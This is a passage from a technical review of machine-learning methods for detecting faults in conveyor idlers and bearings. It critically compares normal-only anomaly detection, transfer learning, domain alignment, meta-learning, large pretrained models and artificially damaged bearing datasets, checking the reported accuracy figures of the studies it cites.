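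A tighter tolerance would help only with faults that have a characteristic frequency, and some have none. The formulas apply to a local defect that the balls strike at regular intervals. Ball faults are the hardest of these to find, according to Konstantin-Hansen, because the damaged spot on a rolling ball may touch the rings only some of the time. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2021) also warns that some faulty bearings never show the classic frequencies, and recommends adding general measures such as kurtosis and overall vibration. These can detect a bearing that has lost its grease or worn evenly all the way round, but they don't identify the fault. A stone jammed against a roller has no fault frequency to calculate, and analysts' reports can't help with a kind of damage that no analyst has described.

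## The case for learning only what a healthy machine looks like

Normal-only training uses only recordings of healthy machines, so the detector never learns what a fault is. It raises an alarm when a new recording differs too much from those recordings. Similarly, anyone who knows how a conveyor normally sounds can notice when a jammed stone changes that sound, even though the stone has no fault frequency.

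One argument for training only on healthy data is that they are easy to get. Lugani, Pichler and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Adaptation for Anomalous Sound Detection at Low False-Positive Rate*, put a microphone in a steelworks building where 13 vibrating screens prepare raw material for a blast furnace, and collected 53 hours of normal running. Real faults were too rare to wait for, so experienced plant staff recreated some, such as broken springs and loose metal plates, which gave 400 seconds of recordings.

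The other argument is that the next fault may be of a kind nobody has recorded. Hayton, Tarassenko and colleagues made this case for Rolls-Royce engines in *Support Vector Novelty Detection Applied to Jet Engine Vibration Spectra*. A database often holds only one example of a given abnormality, and an engine on test may show one that has never occurred before. But they concede that an ordinary classifier trained on both healthy and faulty examples is "certainly preferable" if the recorded faults are representative of future ones. The choice of method therefore depends largely on whether the next fault will resemble the recorded ones. A pit in a bearing ring probably will, because it causes knocks at a rate that engineers can calculate. There is less reason to expect this of a stone or a missing roller.

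### Three ways to describe normal

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the healthy recordings. Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, introduced it as a function that is positive where the data normally lie and negative elsewhere. Each recording x_i is a list of measurements, and a mapping φ turns it into a point in a space with many dimensions. Training then solves this problem:

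minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξ_i − ρ

subject to w · φ(x_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

Here n is the number of healthy recordings, and w and ρ define a flat boundary in that space. A recording counts as normal if w · φ(x) is at least ρ. Making ρ large while keeping w short pushes the boundary away from the origin and up against the healthy points. Each ξ_i is the amount by which recording i falls short of the boundary, and it adds to the total that training minimizes.

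Nobody has to compute φ itself. Training only needs the similarity between pairs of recordings, commonly k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), which is 1 for identical recordings and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant c sets how quickly the similarity falls off. The finished detector is

f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x) − ρ

where the weights α_i are often zero for all but a few of the healthy recordings. If a new recording resembles none of those few, the sum is near zero, f is negative, and the alarm goes off.

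The setting ν limits the share of training recordings that can fall outside the boundary, but it doesn't limit false alarms on other machines. Hayton and colleagues trained on 99 healthy engines with ν at 0.1, so at most about 10% of those could fall outside. Of 40 healthy engines held out of training, 11 (28%) fell outside. The detector also missed 2 of the 23 engines that Rolls-Royce's experts had labelled abnormal.

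An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes a recording into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Having practised only on healthy recordings, it should rebuild those well and others badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the m original values x_j and the rebuilt values x̂_j:

E = (1/m) Σ (x_j − x̂_j)²

The weak point of this approach is its assumption that an autoencoder will reconstruct unfamiliar recordings badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that this assumption can fail. Suppose two vibration sensors on a healthy machine always give equal readings, between 1 and 5. An autoencoder that can store only one number learns to store their average and return it for both sensors. It turns a reading of (2, 5) into (3.5, 3.5), an error of 2.25, so the detector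 flags it. But it returns (50, 50) unchanged, with an error of zero, so the detector rates the machine as normal even though it is shaking at least ten times as hard as it did when healthy. The proof covers linear autoencoders, but Bouman and Heskes also found non-linear networks that could reconstruct points far from any healthy data.

Nearest-neighbour detection avoids this problem. The system stores healthy recordings and scores each new recording by its distance to the closest one. The reading (50, 50) lies about 64 units from (5, 5), so it gets a very high score. *Anomalous Sound Detection Using Separation Features and Paired-Mixture Representation Learning* (2026) scores machine sounds this way. It belongs to a line of work that grew around DCASE, a challenge in which teams detect faulty machines using recordings of healthy ones. The drawback is that a healthy machine also gets a high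 score when it runs in a way nobody recorded.

### Seventeen drills

*Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Early Identification of Drill Jamming* (Silva, de Araújo and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a model trained only on healthy metal drilling with one that has seen faults. The researchers ran 17 4 mm drills until they failed and recorded them with an ultrasonic microphone. The drills were nominally alike, but nine lasted 30 holes or fewer and one lasted 107. For each drill in turn, the researchers trained on the other 16 and tested on the one left out.

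The normal-only model was an autoencoder trained on the first five holes of each training drill. Its threshold was the 99.5th percentile of the training errors. The comparison model, XGBoost, was trained on labelled examples from the first half of a drill's life, labelled healthy, and the last fifth, labelled failing.

| | Failing drills caught | Healthy phases with an alarm | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
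| Autoencoder, healthy data only | 17 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost, healthy and failing data | 8 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 0.76 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that wear is easier to detect as a departure from a healthy state than as a pattern that repeats from drill to drill. The AUROC supports them, though the margin is modest for 17 drills. The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence, because an alarm that is always on would also catch 17 of 17. They also report F1, which balances the detection rate against the share of alarms that are real. The autoencoder scores 0.81 and XGBoost 0.55, which is lower than the 0.67 that the permanent alarm would score.

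Some of the eight early alarms may reflect real wear, since the autoencoder learned only from the first five holes and the test counted everything up to mid-life as healthy. Silva and colleagues consider early alarms easy to deal with, because someone only has to look at the drill. That is reasonable for a machine with one drill, but much less so for a conveyor with ten thousand idlers.

### Idler sounds from a coal port

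Alharbi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CASSAD*, tried normal-only training on idlers in working conveyors. They drove along the conveyors of Port Waratah Coal Services in New South Wales with a sound analyser outside the car window, stopping 2 to 4 m from any loud noise they heard. They cut the recordings into four-second clips, 257 normal and 211 abnormal. The abnormal clips covered three stages of bearing fault.

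CASSAD describes each clip by its musical pitch. It uses chroma features, which measure how much energy falls on each of the 12 notes of the Western scale, regardless of octave. It calculates these in three ways, smooths out short noises and averages over time, which leaves 36 numbers per clip. A one-class support vector machine learned from 128 normal clips plus copies with added noise, 512 in all. The test used the other 129 normal clips and all 211 abnormal ones.

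The AUROC was 0.96 and the accuracy about 91%, against an AUROC of 0.74 for an autoencoder. The two AUROCs aren't comparable. The 0.74 is exactly the average of the autoencoder's detection rate and its success rate on healthy clips at a single threshold, which is the result of calculating AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores and is normally too low. The published percentages allow a fairer comparison because they work out to the same number of false alarms for both.

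| | Faulty clips found | Healthy clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CASSAD | 195 of 211 (92%) | 16 of 129 (12%) |
| Autoencoder | 129 of 211 (61%) | 16 of 129 (12%) |

So CASSAD was much better, but a false-alarm rate of 12% is high. Among 10,000 idlers with 100 faulty ones, it would flag 92 of the faulty idlers and about 1,230 healthy ones, so 7% of its alarms would be real.

Even these figures probably overstate the detector's performance. Alharbi and colleagues don't give the number of idlers or say that they kept all the clips from each idler in the same set. Clips from one long recording could therefore be in both the training and test sets, a form of data leakage. The leakage can't involve faulty clips, because none were used for training. But a healthy test clip may come from an idler that was also in the training set, which would make the clip look more normal and reduce false alarms.

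The threshold is a second problem. The researchers picked it from the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and took the point where the difference between the two was largest. Drawing that curve requires clips already known to be faulty. All 211 faulty clips were in the test set, so the threshold must have come from clips that also counted towards the result. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) follows a stricter rule and uses faulty recordings only for evaluation. CASSAD's accuracy doesn't meet that rule, but the autoencoder's does, because its threshold came from the errors on its healthy training clips.

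AUROC needs no threshold, but it still depends on the choice of features. Alharbi and colleagues tried 16 combinations of features and averaging with their one-class detector, and AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.96. A mine without labelled faults could not tell which of the 16 to install.

If the abnormal clips come from places where a person in a car noticed a loud noise, the test covers faults that an inspector driving past could already hear and provides little evidence about quieter ones. The paper also doesn't state whether the car was standing still for the normal clips. If it was moving, engine and wind noise might have helped to tell normal and abnormal clips apart.

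CASSAD did about as well as models trained with fault labels. On an earlier set of 255 clips it reached an accuracy of 93.0%, against 92.2% for the best classifier built on YAMNet, a network pre-trained on everyday sounds. That is good evidence for training only on normal data, though it comes from one site. *Intelligent Fault Detection for Belt Conveyor Idlers Using Machine Learning* (2026), the thesis that includes CASSAD, calls for tests at more sites before large-scale use. It also lists as a limitation that the approach only classifies a machine as normal or abnormal. That doesn't help a planner decide whether to replace a roller today or next month, and the thesis returns to labelled fault stages for its next model.

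### Locating the faulty roller

A detector with several sensors can at least locate a fault. MIRA, the system that Nam and colleagues built on their seven-metre test conveyor, is an autoencoder based on a transformer, a network that can relate every part of its input to every other part. During training, the software hides a random 20% of each input, and the network has to fill in the gaps from the surrounding readings. This is meant to teach it how signals from neighbouring sensors normally relate to each other. Accuracy was much lower without any hiding.

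Each of the ten sensor units has its own threshold, set without fault labels at the largest reconstruction error the unit produced on healthy recordings reserved for this purpose. When a unit's error exceeds its threshold, the system flags the two or three nearest rollers. Nam and colleagues trained the system on healthy running at three belt speeds and tested it at six.

| Condition | Two-second windows judged correctly | Location correct |
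|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 97.2% | |
| Dirt in the bearing | 100% | 96.6% |
| Stone against the roller | 99.95% | 91.4% |
| Roller missing | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Seal missing | 99.4% | 98.7% |

A missing roller was the hardest fault to detect, probably because it makes no noise of its own. At the slowest speed, the system missed nearly 9% of the windows with a missing roller.

The healthy row matters most in practice. If 2.8% of healthy windows raise an alarm and there are 1,800 windows an hour, seven metres of conveyor will produce about 50 false alarms an hour. If they came at random, waiting for three in a row before alerting anyone would cut them to about one a day. But the causes of false alarms, such as rain, often last more than a few seconds. During rain, 2% to 9% of healthy windows raised an alarm, depending on belt speed.

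The location figures are based on lenient scoring, which counts an answer as correct if the faulty roller is among those named. An alarm on every sensor would list all 14 rollers and so always count as correct. A narrow answer still leaves a fitter two or three rollers to check, which is good enough for most purposes.

The system may also have detected the effects of refitting a roller rather than the fault itself. Installing a fault requires removing or opening the roller and putting it back, which may change its sound. Removing and refitting a healthy roller would test this, but the paper reports no such run. The missing-seal result adds to the doubt, because a bearing that has just lost its outer seal should still run much as before, yet the system flagged the roller in more than 99% of windows.

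### A healthy machine at a new speed

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multimodal Industrial Fault Analysis*, tested fault detection by models trained only on normal data. They used a chain conveyor, which carries workpieces along a production line, and recorded it with three audio devices, two of them phones, and with vibration sensors on the motor and at the far end. The data set has 6,669 five-second clips at five speeds and three loads. The faults are a misaligned guide rail, a dry chain, a loose chain and a foreign object in the chain's path. Two loudspeakers replayed noise from a real factory during some of the recordings.

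Six networks, pre-trained on large collections of audio, each converted the clips into lists of numbers. For each sensor channel, a nearest-neighbour detector measured the distance from a clip to the closest healthy training clip and rescaled it to between 0 and 1, then averaged the results across channels. The training set contained healthy clips recorded at speed settings 20 to 80 (not physical units). The test set contained every faulty clip and all the healthy clips at setting 100, which was not used in training.

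With audio, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.95, depending on the network. With vibration, it was between 0.20 and 0.78, and three of the six networks scored below 0.5. Adding vibration to audio made four of the six worse.

Random guessing would score 0.5, so 0.20 means that the detector was systematically wrong. This can happen because all 493 healthy test clips were at the new speed, while 3,180 of the 4,743 faulty clips were at speeds 60 and 80, the speeds of its healthy training clips. A different speed changes the whole vibration signal, so a healthy conveyor at an unfamiliar speed can look more abnormal to the detector than a damaged one at a familiar speed.

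A detector that reacted only to speed, and not to faults, would rank every healthy test clip as more abnormal than the 3,180 faulty clips at familiar speeds and tie with the 1,563 faulty clips at speed 100. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be 0.5 × 1,563 / 4,743, or 0.16. The worst network's AUROC of 0.20 is close to that. Reversing that network's score would raise its AUROC to 0.80, but it would then be detecting speed 100 rather than faults.

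The vibration signal did contain information about the faults. When Chen and colleagues trained the same networks on labelled examples of each fault, the networks identified the condition correctly from vibration alone in 72% to 91% of clips. That test was easier, because the withheld speed, 80, lay between speeds in the training data. Still, the result suggests that the normal-only score could not separate important differences from unimportant ones, and that fault labels would have made this possible.

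### Unusual is not the same as faulty

The general objection to normal-only training is that a score based on distance from normal doesn't distinguish machine faults from other changes in the recorded sound. Load, microphone position and background noise also change the recording of a healthy machine. So does a faulty cable, which causes many of the uninformative alarms that analysts in Sweden complained about.

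Supporters reply that the remedy is more healthy data, which mines have plenty of. When Nam and colleagues tested their system in the rain, its success rate in locating dirty bearings fell from 97% to 72%. Retraining it with healthy recordings made in the rain raised the rate to 91%, though they don't report how many false alarms remained. In another test, a version trained at only one belt speed still classified about 95% of windows correctly across all six speeds. But someone has to anticipate each condition or wait for it to cause a run of false alarms.

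A more awkward problem is that the "healthy" data may contain faults. *Serial-OE* (2025) explains that an autoencoder trained on some faulty recordings learns to rebuild them too, which lowers their error and makes such faults harder to detect. Conveyors are particularly exposed because they have so many rollers. If 1% of rollers are failing at any time, a kilometre with 2,700 rollers has 27 bad ones on the day the engineers record their baseline. The same problem affects the simple energy ratio that Liu and colleagues used with their optical fibre, because a roller that is already knocking during the baseline period will score near zero until it gets worse.

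Continuous updating could make this worse. Nam and colleagues propose keeping a rolling store of recent normal recordings and retraining on it at intervals to keep up with weather and wear. A bearing that deteriorates over months would change only slightly between updates, and each change could enter the store as normal. Comparing new recordings with the original baseline as well would reduce this risk, but harmless changes would then cause more false alarms.

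The one-class support vector machine has some built-in protection against faulty recordings in its training data. An engineer who suspects that 2% of the recordings are faulty can set ν slightly above 0.02, which leaves room for them outside the boundary. Hayton and colleagues also note that moving such an outlier further out, in the direction of w, doesn't shift the boundary. This protection only works if the faulty recordings are few and look different from the rest. If a hundred rollers all have the same worn seal, their recordings will look like a normal group.

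As a compromise, Lugani and colleagues suggest starting with healthy data alone and using the first fault when it comes. Their steelworks detector compresses each sound clip and scores how improbable the result is among healthy clips. With healthy data only, it found 64% of the faulty clips at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A new clip starts every second, so that is 36 false alarms an hour. At a rate of 0.1%, or 3.6 an hour, it found only 9%.

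They then took the faulty clips from one machine, between 60 and 220 seconds of sound, and adjusted the network to push those clips away from the healthy ones, keeping the description of healthy sound fixed. On the other two machines, the detection rate rose to 89% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and to 61% at 0.1%. They chose the settings for this step without looking at the test faults, so the result avoids the problem with CASSAD's threshold.

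Hayton and colleagues saw a similar effect in jet engines, where using the average of the known abnormal engines better separated healthy engines from abnormal ones. In the steelworks, at the lowest false-alarm rate, a few minutes of faulty sound improved the detector more than the roughly 33 hours of healthy sound it had learned from. But plant staff recreated all of those faults in one building, and there were only a few kinds. The gain may be much smaller for a fault that sounds like none of them, which is the case normal-only training is meant to cover.

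## Borrowing faults from other machines, or making them

A single conveyor gives a model few faults to learn from, so some engineers want to apply knowledge from other sources to it: recordings of other machines, large networks already trained on general sound or vibration, and faults that people have simulated or made on purpose, such as bearings damaged in a laboratory.

The best argument for borrowing faults from other machines is that bearings are standard parts. A 6204 bearing has much the same geometry in a pump as in an idler, and a pit in its outer ring causes about three impacts per turn in both. A network trained on hundreds of pits from other machines shouldn't have to start from nothing. It could also identify the type of fault, which a detector trained only on healthy data can't do.

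Domain shift, a change in the data between training and use, makes it hard to borrow faults from other machines. A new speed, sensor, machine or site can cause it. The same pit makes different housings ring at different frequencies, and a sensor further away picks up a weaker signal. In domain adaptation, engineers adjust the model with data from the new setting, usually without fault labels. In domain generalization, they try to train a model that works in the new setting without any data from it.

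### Reusing a trained network

The simplest method is to reuse a network that has already learned a related task, changing only part of it. In a network trained on sound, the early layers turn a recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that describes its general character. The last layers turn the embedding into an answer, such as "dog" or "siren". An engineer replaces the last layers with a small new classifier and trains it on the few fault recordings available. In fine-tuning, the engineer also lets the remaining original layers change a little.

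*Intelligent Fault Detection for Belt Conveyor Idlers Using Machine Learning*, the thesis that produced the CASSAD detector, began this way. Its first data set had 255 four-second clips of idlers in four classes: normal and three stages of fault. YAMNet, pre-trained on everyday sounds, turned each clip into embeddings, and a smaller network that reads a sequence both forwards and backwards chose the class. This method classified 90.59% of clips correctly.

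An accuracy of 90.59% is good for so few examples, especially as the task was harder than telling healthy from faulty. But it amounts to 231 of 255 clips, or 77 of 85 if the test used a third of them, so the margin of error is roughly four to six percentage points. That is too wide to rank this model against others that score a little higher or lower. A later network in the thesis, designed for idler sound, reached 92.1% on an enlarged set of 468 clips and slightly beat the best YAMNet version on the same recordings. The advantage of pre-training may therefore shrink quickly as local data accumulate.

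The journal version, *Belt Conveyor Idlers Fault Detection Using Acoustic Analysis and Deep Learning Algorithm* (2024), also tested the approach on MIMII, a public collection of factory machine sounds. The AUROC was 0.84 for fans, 0.93 for valves, 0.94 for pumps and 0.97 for sliding rails. The reported gains imply baseline scores of only 0.53 to 0.70. Part of the gain may come from training on labelled faults, because the usual baseline for these recordings is an autoencoder trained without them.

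Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence on labels when they used pre-trained networks on their chain conveyor. The networks worked well once they had labelled examples of each fault. With those labels, vibration was better for detecting a dropped screw, sound was better for detecting a loose chain, and combining the two usually helped.

### Photographs, sound maps and four bad rollers

A network trained on one kind of data can even be reused on another. Siami and colleagues sent a robot along 150 m of conveyor at an open-pit mine in Poland, where it filmed 100 idlers in ordinary and infrared light and recorded their sound. Two of the four faulty idlers had early bearing damage that the microphone picked up but that produced no unusual heat. The other two had seized, so they were hot and silent.

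The researchers turned each sound recording into a map of cyclic spectral coherence, which shows how strongly the energy at each frequency rises and falls at each knocking rate. This is much like running envelope analysis on every frequency band at once. They fed the photographs and sound maps into four networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of everyday pictures. A random forest or XGBoost then classified the features from these networks.

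Siami and colleagues had few examples of faults, so they made more from the ones they had. They took 15 photographs of each seized roller from different angles and two of each healthy one, then flipped and rotated all of them to get 240 images. They also added noise and blur to the rare sound maps, which raised the total from 17 to 35.

The best combination for photographs classified 93.75% of them correctly. The scores are consistent with a test set of 48 images, 24 of them showing seized rollers, of which the best combination missed 3 and the worst missed 14. Siami and colleagues say that seized rollers were repeatedly classed as healthy. Two combinations scored 100% on the sound maps, but all the published sound accuracies are multiples of one eighth, which suggests a test of eight maps. Every faulty map also came from one of the same two rollers, so a test map could be a slightly blurred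 copy of a training map. The researchers warn that the sound result may overstate how well the method generalizes.

They also combined the two classifiers. The sound classifier had a fixed weight of 1, and the photograph classifier had a weight that depended on the roller's temperature T:

t = (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min)

T_min and T_max are the lowest and highest temperatures among the inspected rollers. If these are 20 °C and 80 °C, a roller at 65 °C gets a weight of 0.75. Weighting by temperature makes sense for a seized roller, which is hot and makes no bearing noise. But the hottest roller always gets a weight of 1, even on a healthy conveyor where it is only 4 °C warmer than the coolest.

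On nine idlers, accuracy was 75% with sound alone, 50% with photographs alone and 85% with both. Nine idlers can't give any of these figures (seven correct would be 78% and eight 89%), so the last is best read as one or two mistakes. The study shows that features learned from everyday photographs can be useful on a sound map. Four faulty rollers from one site are not enough to estimate how often the method would miss a fault.

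### Making two machines look alike

When a plant has many unlabelled recordings but no known faults, engineers can try to align its data with data from a machine whose faults are known. They train a network to produce features that classify the known faults correctly and have the same distribution on both machines. This requires a measure of the distance between the two distributions, most commonly the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

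Let s_1 to s_n be the features of n recordings from the old machine (the source), and t_1 to t_n those from the new one (the target). The similarity of two recordings is k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The width σ sets how quickly similarity falls off. Then

MMD² = (1/n²) ΣΣ k(s_i, s_j) + (1/n²) ΣΣ k(t_i, t_j) − (2/n²) ΣΣ k(s_i, t_j)

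MMD² is the average similarity within the source, plus the average within the target, minus twice the average between them. Suppose each recording has one feature, σ is 1, the source values are 0 and 1, and the target values are 2 and 3. The average similarity is 0.80 within each machine and 0.22 between them, so MMD² is 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.44 = 1.16. MMD² falls to 0.43 if the network shifts the target values to 1 and 2, and to zero if it shifts them to 0 and 1.

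During training, the network minimizes its classification error on the source plus some multiple of MMD². Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Studentized Multi-Kernel MMD for Cross-Condition Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, divide the discrepancy by an estimate of its own random variation and reduce the weight of the alignment term once it stops changing much. Their average accuracy was 89.32% over six transfers between operating conditions on a bearing rig and 73.86% over twelve on a gearbox. Ordinary alignment with several kernel widths was 2.16 and 2.39 points lower.

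They also never used target labels to decide when to stop training. A researcher who picks the version with the highest target accuracy is relying on labels that a mine wouldn't have. But each transfer was to a different speed or load on the same rig, which is much easier than transferring to another machine.

The MMD formula contains no fault labels, so MMD² can be zero even when every diagnosis is wrong. In the small example above, this would happen if 0 meant healthy and 1 meant faulty on the old machine, and the reverse were true on the new one. Nothing in the target data would reveal the error.

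Alignment also works badly if faults are much rarer on one machine than on the other. Suppose half the source recordings are faulty but only 1% of the target recordings are. A perfect match between the two distributions would place about half the target recordings among the source faults, and nearly all of those would be healthy. Benchmarks usually include many faults from both machines, so this problem rarely appears in them, but it would on a working conveyor.

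Adversarial alignment replaces the formula with a second network. Ren, Gan and Yu (2026), in *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Contrastive Learning for Semi-Supervised Generalization Fault Diagnosis*, describe the usual arrangement:

1. A feature extractor turns the vibration signal into features, and a classifier uses them to name the fault.
2. A second classifier, the domain discriminator, uses the same features to guess which operating condition the recording came from.
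3. Training improves the discriminator's guesses in the normal way. On the way back to the feature extractor, however, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the correction, so the extractor changes in whatever direction makes those guesses worse.

If the discriminator does no better than chance, the features no longer reveal the operating condition, but they may also have lost useful information. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* points out that an engineer may need features tied to a particular speed or load to tell similar faults apart.

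Ren and colleagues study a harder case, where only one of several known operating conditions has fault labels and no data from the target condition is available during training. A common remedy is to have the model label the remaining recordings and then train it on these pseudo-labels. They warn that this reinforces the model's mistakes when the conditions differ a lot. Their method adjusts the pseudo-labels to each condition and gives uncertain recordings a softer influence instead of a firm label.

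### Practising for an unfamiliar machine

Meta-learning trains a model to adapt quickly. The best-known version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), splits the available faults or conditions into many small tasks. For each task i, it starts from the shared weights θ and takes a step that reduces the error L_i on a few examples:

θ_i = θ − α ∇L_i(θ)

Here α is the step size. The method then tests θ_i on other examples from the same task and changes θ to reduce the error after the step. After many rounds, θ may not be very good at any one task, but a few examples should be enough to make it good at a new one.

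*Few-Shot Bearing Fault Diagnosis Based on Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020) applied meta-learning to the scarcity of real faults. It used 13 bearings from a Paderborn University data set: one healthy, six damaged by hand and six worn out in accelerated tests. The model was trained on the hand-made damage and then had to learn the real damage from a few examples. This is a sensible design for a plant that has access to a workshop and can supply a few real examples.

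### One model for all bearings

The most ambitious version of this approach is to train one large model on many data sets and use it on any machine. Two papers from 2026 test this by withholding whole data sets from training, so the test bearings, rig and sensors are all new to the model.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested *YOTOnet* ("you only train once") on five public bearing data sets. The network processes the signal at several time scales, adds information from its frequency spectrum, and passes the result to a few of its small "expert" networks. It chooses the experts from the signal alone, without a description of the machine. The researchers tried all 30 ways of dividing the five data sets between training and testing. They scored the model with F1, calculated here for fault types instead of alarms.

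| Data sets in training | Average F1 on the others |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.614 |
| 3 | 0.641 |
| 4 | 0.705 |

Training YOTOnet on more data sets clearly helped, and this is the main evidence for the idea that scale will solve the problem. But the model only had to distinguish pits in the inner ring of a damaged bearing from pits in the outer ring. The data contained no healthy bearings, so the study doesn't test fault detection. Random guessing between the two answers scores about 0.5, and a model trained on one data set did hardly better.

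The scores behind the average also varied widely. With four data sets in training, F1 was 0.99 on MFPT, 0.91 on Ottawa, 0.75 on XJTU, 0.58 on HUST and 0.30 on Case Western Reserve. In the Case Western Reserve data, 68% of the samples are outer-ring faults. A program that always answered "outer ring" would score about 0.40 or 0.55 there, depending on how the two classes are averaged, so YOTOnet did worse than that. Wang and colleagues conclude that YOTOnet beat three established methods on every test set, but in their own results two of those methods scored higher on Case Western Reserve.

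The average F1 rose to 0.99 with 256 labelled samples, but using that many labels makes the result less impressive. If the samples came from the data set under test, they would make up 70% of the 363 samples in MFPT. A mine with 256 labelled faults from its own machines would have much less need for data from other machines.

The fusion model's test is more useful for fault detection because it includes healthy bearings. The model takes in the vibration signal, summary statistics, images of the spectrum and a text description of the bearing and its operating conditions. It converts these into a form that LLaMA, an open language model with about three billion weights, can process. It compares the result with written descriptions of a healthy bearing and four kinds of fault, and chooses the closest.

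To avoid retraining the whole language model, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. One 3,072-by-3,072 matrix in LLaMA has about 9.4 million weights. The addition to it is the product of two thin matrices with a total of 49,152 weights, about half a percent as many.

The model's headline accuracy of 99.40% comes from ten public data sets mixed together and split at random, with no rig or bearing withheld from training. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers withheld each data set in turn. They then gave the model up to five labelled samples per fault type, under each of up to three operating conditions, and tested it on the rest.

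| Withheld data set | Correct type, no local data | Healthy or faulty, no local data | Correct type, five samples | Healthy or faulty, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve | 33% | 74% | 69% | 100% |
| Paderborn | 41% | 63% | 82% | 88% |
| JNU | 48% | 66% | 99% | 99% |
| MFPT | 48% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| MAFAULDA | 42% | 65% | 60% | 77% |
| XJTU | 20% | 68% | 96% | 99% |
| IMS | 44% | 69% | 75% | 83% |
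| HUST | 28% | 76% | 57% | 83% |
| SQV | 63% | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| SDUST | 31% | 91% | 66% | 90% |

The researchers say the model can't yet diagnose an unfamiliar machine reliably. They take the scores in the second column as a sign that it has learned a general picture of bearing health, but this is doubtful. Those ten scores average 73%, while a program that always answered "faulty" would score 71% on the mixed test set, because 71% of the samples are faulty. The comparison is rough because the share of faults differs between data sets, but it leaves little evidence that the model could detect faults on a new machine without help.

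The last two columns give the strongest support for borrowing. A handful of local samples raised average accuracy on fault type from 40% to 80%, and average accuracy at telling healthy from faulty to 92%. On the Paderborn data, the model reached 82% with 45 samples, while UniFault, another large model trained on bearing data, reached 77% with 100. Some of this gain may come from the model recognizing individual bearings, because a rig has few of them and the test samples probably include the same bearings as the local samples.

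The model also had trouble with new speeds and loads on familiar rigs. When the researchers withheld one operating condition at a time, it scored above 80% in 17 of 26 tests. They blame the failures mainly on conditions at or beyond the edge of the training range, but their results don't fit this well. On HUST, accuracy was 63% at 65 turns per second, although the training data included 60 and 70, and 57% at 40, although it included 35 and 60. At 20, the lowest speed in the data set, accuracy was 88%. So a plant can't assume the model will be accurate at a new speed just because it was trained on slower and faster ones.

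### Damage made in the workshop

When no real faults are available, engineers can damage parts deliberately. The label is then certain, because the person who drilled the hole knows where it is. The Case Western Reserve bearing dataset, probably the most widely used in the field, contains only damage of this kind. *A Machine Learning Dataset of Artificial Inner Ring Damages* (2025) varies speed, load and mounting position around known machined damage, so that researchers can study how each of these shifts the data.

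Made damage is only useful if it resembles the real thing, and the Paderborn data set allows a direct comparison. Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues, in *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems*, published in 2016, tested 32 ball bearings of type 6203, slightly smaller than the common idler bearing. Six were healthy. Twelve had artificial damage, seven on the outer ring and five on the inner, which the researchers made by three methods:

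- They cut a trench 0.25 mm long and 1 to 2 mm deep with electrical sparks.
- They drilled holes 0.9, 2 or 3 mm wide.
- They roughened a patch 1 to 4 mm long with a hand-held electric engraver, to imitate a natural pit.

The other fourteen bearings had damage that grew while they ran. To produce it, the researchers ran 108 bearings in a test rig under a heavier load than normal, with oil too thin to protect them properly. Eighteen developed damage, with 33 instances in all. About 70% of these were pits from metal fatigue, and nearly all the rest were dents from debris. No ball was damaged. Of the fourteen bearings chosen, five had damage on the outer ring, six on the inner and three on both.

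Each of the 32 bearings then ran in a second rig under four combinations of speed, load and torque. Paderborn University's *Data Sets and Download* lists 20 four-second recordings for each combination, 2,560 in all, or just under three hours. They include vibration and motor current. Lessmeier and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether measuring motor current could replace a vibration sensor. Motor current could identify damage, but much less accurately than vibration.

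They also found that accuracy depended on whether the training data came from artificial or real damage. Vieira and colleagues report that models trained on the artificial damage generalized poorly to natural damage, and for that reason they left all twelve artificially damaged bearings out of their own evaluation. *A Robust Deep Learning System for Motor Bearing Fault Detection* (2023) turned the comparison into a standard pair of tests, one that trains on artificial damage and tests on real damage, and another that uses real damage for both.

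Lessmeier and colleagues suggest a reason. A spark-cut trench or drilled hole has a sharp edge that a natural pit lacks. The artificial damage was also always a single spot, whereas eight of the fourteen worn bearings had several damaged places or more than one kind of damage. The formulas for the fault frequencies still apply to a worn bearing with one pit. But damage that spreads over a longer stretch of the ring causes vibration across a broad range of frequencies, which is hard to separate from noise. A network trained only on artificial damage has no examples of this vibration.

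Even the "real" damage in the Paderborn bearings is only a partial guide to faults on a conveyor, because it came from overload and thin oil in a clean laboratory, while idler bearings run in dust and water. Plastic deformation was the most common damage in the idler bearings that Vasic and colleagues examined, whereas fatigue pits were more than twice as common as all other damage combined in the Paderborn bearings.

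### Simulated and generated signals

Simulations can produce fault data without any real bearings. A typical program draws a bearing's lifetime and type of fault at random, lets the damage grow until the bearing fails, and calculates the vibration at each stage. This can provide thousands of complete histories from first crack to failure, which mines don't record. But the simulated signals contain only the effects that the programmer included. If the programmer left out the bang of a metal belt clip, for example, the model's training data will lack a sound that occurs on real conveyors.

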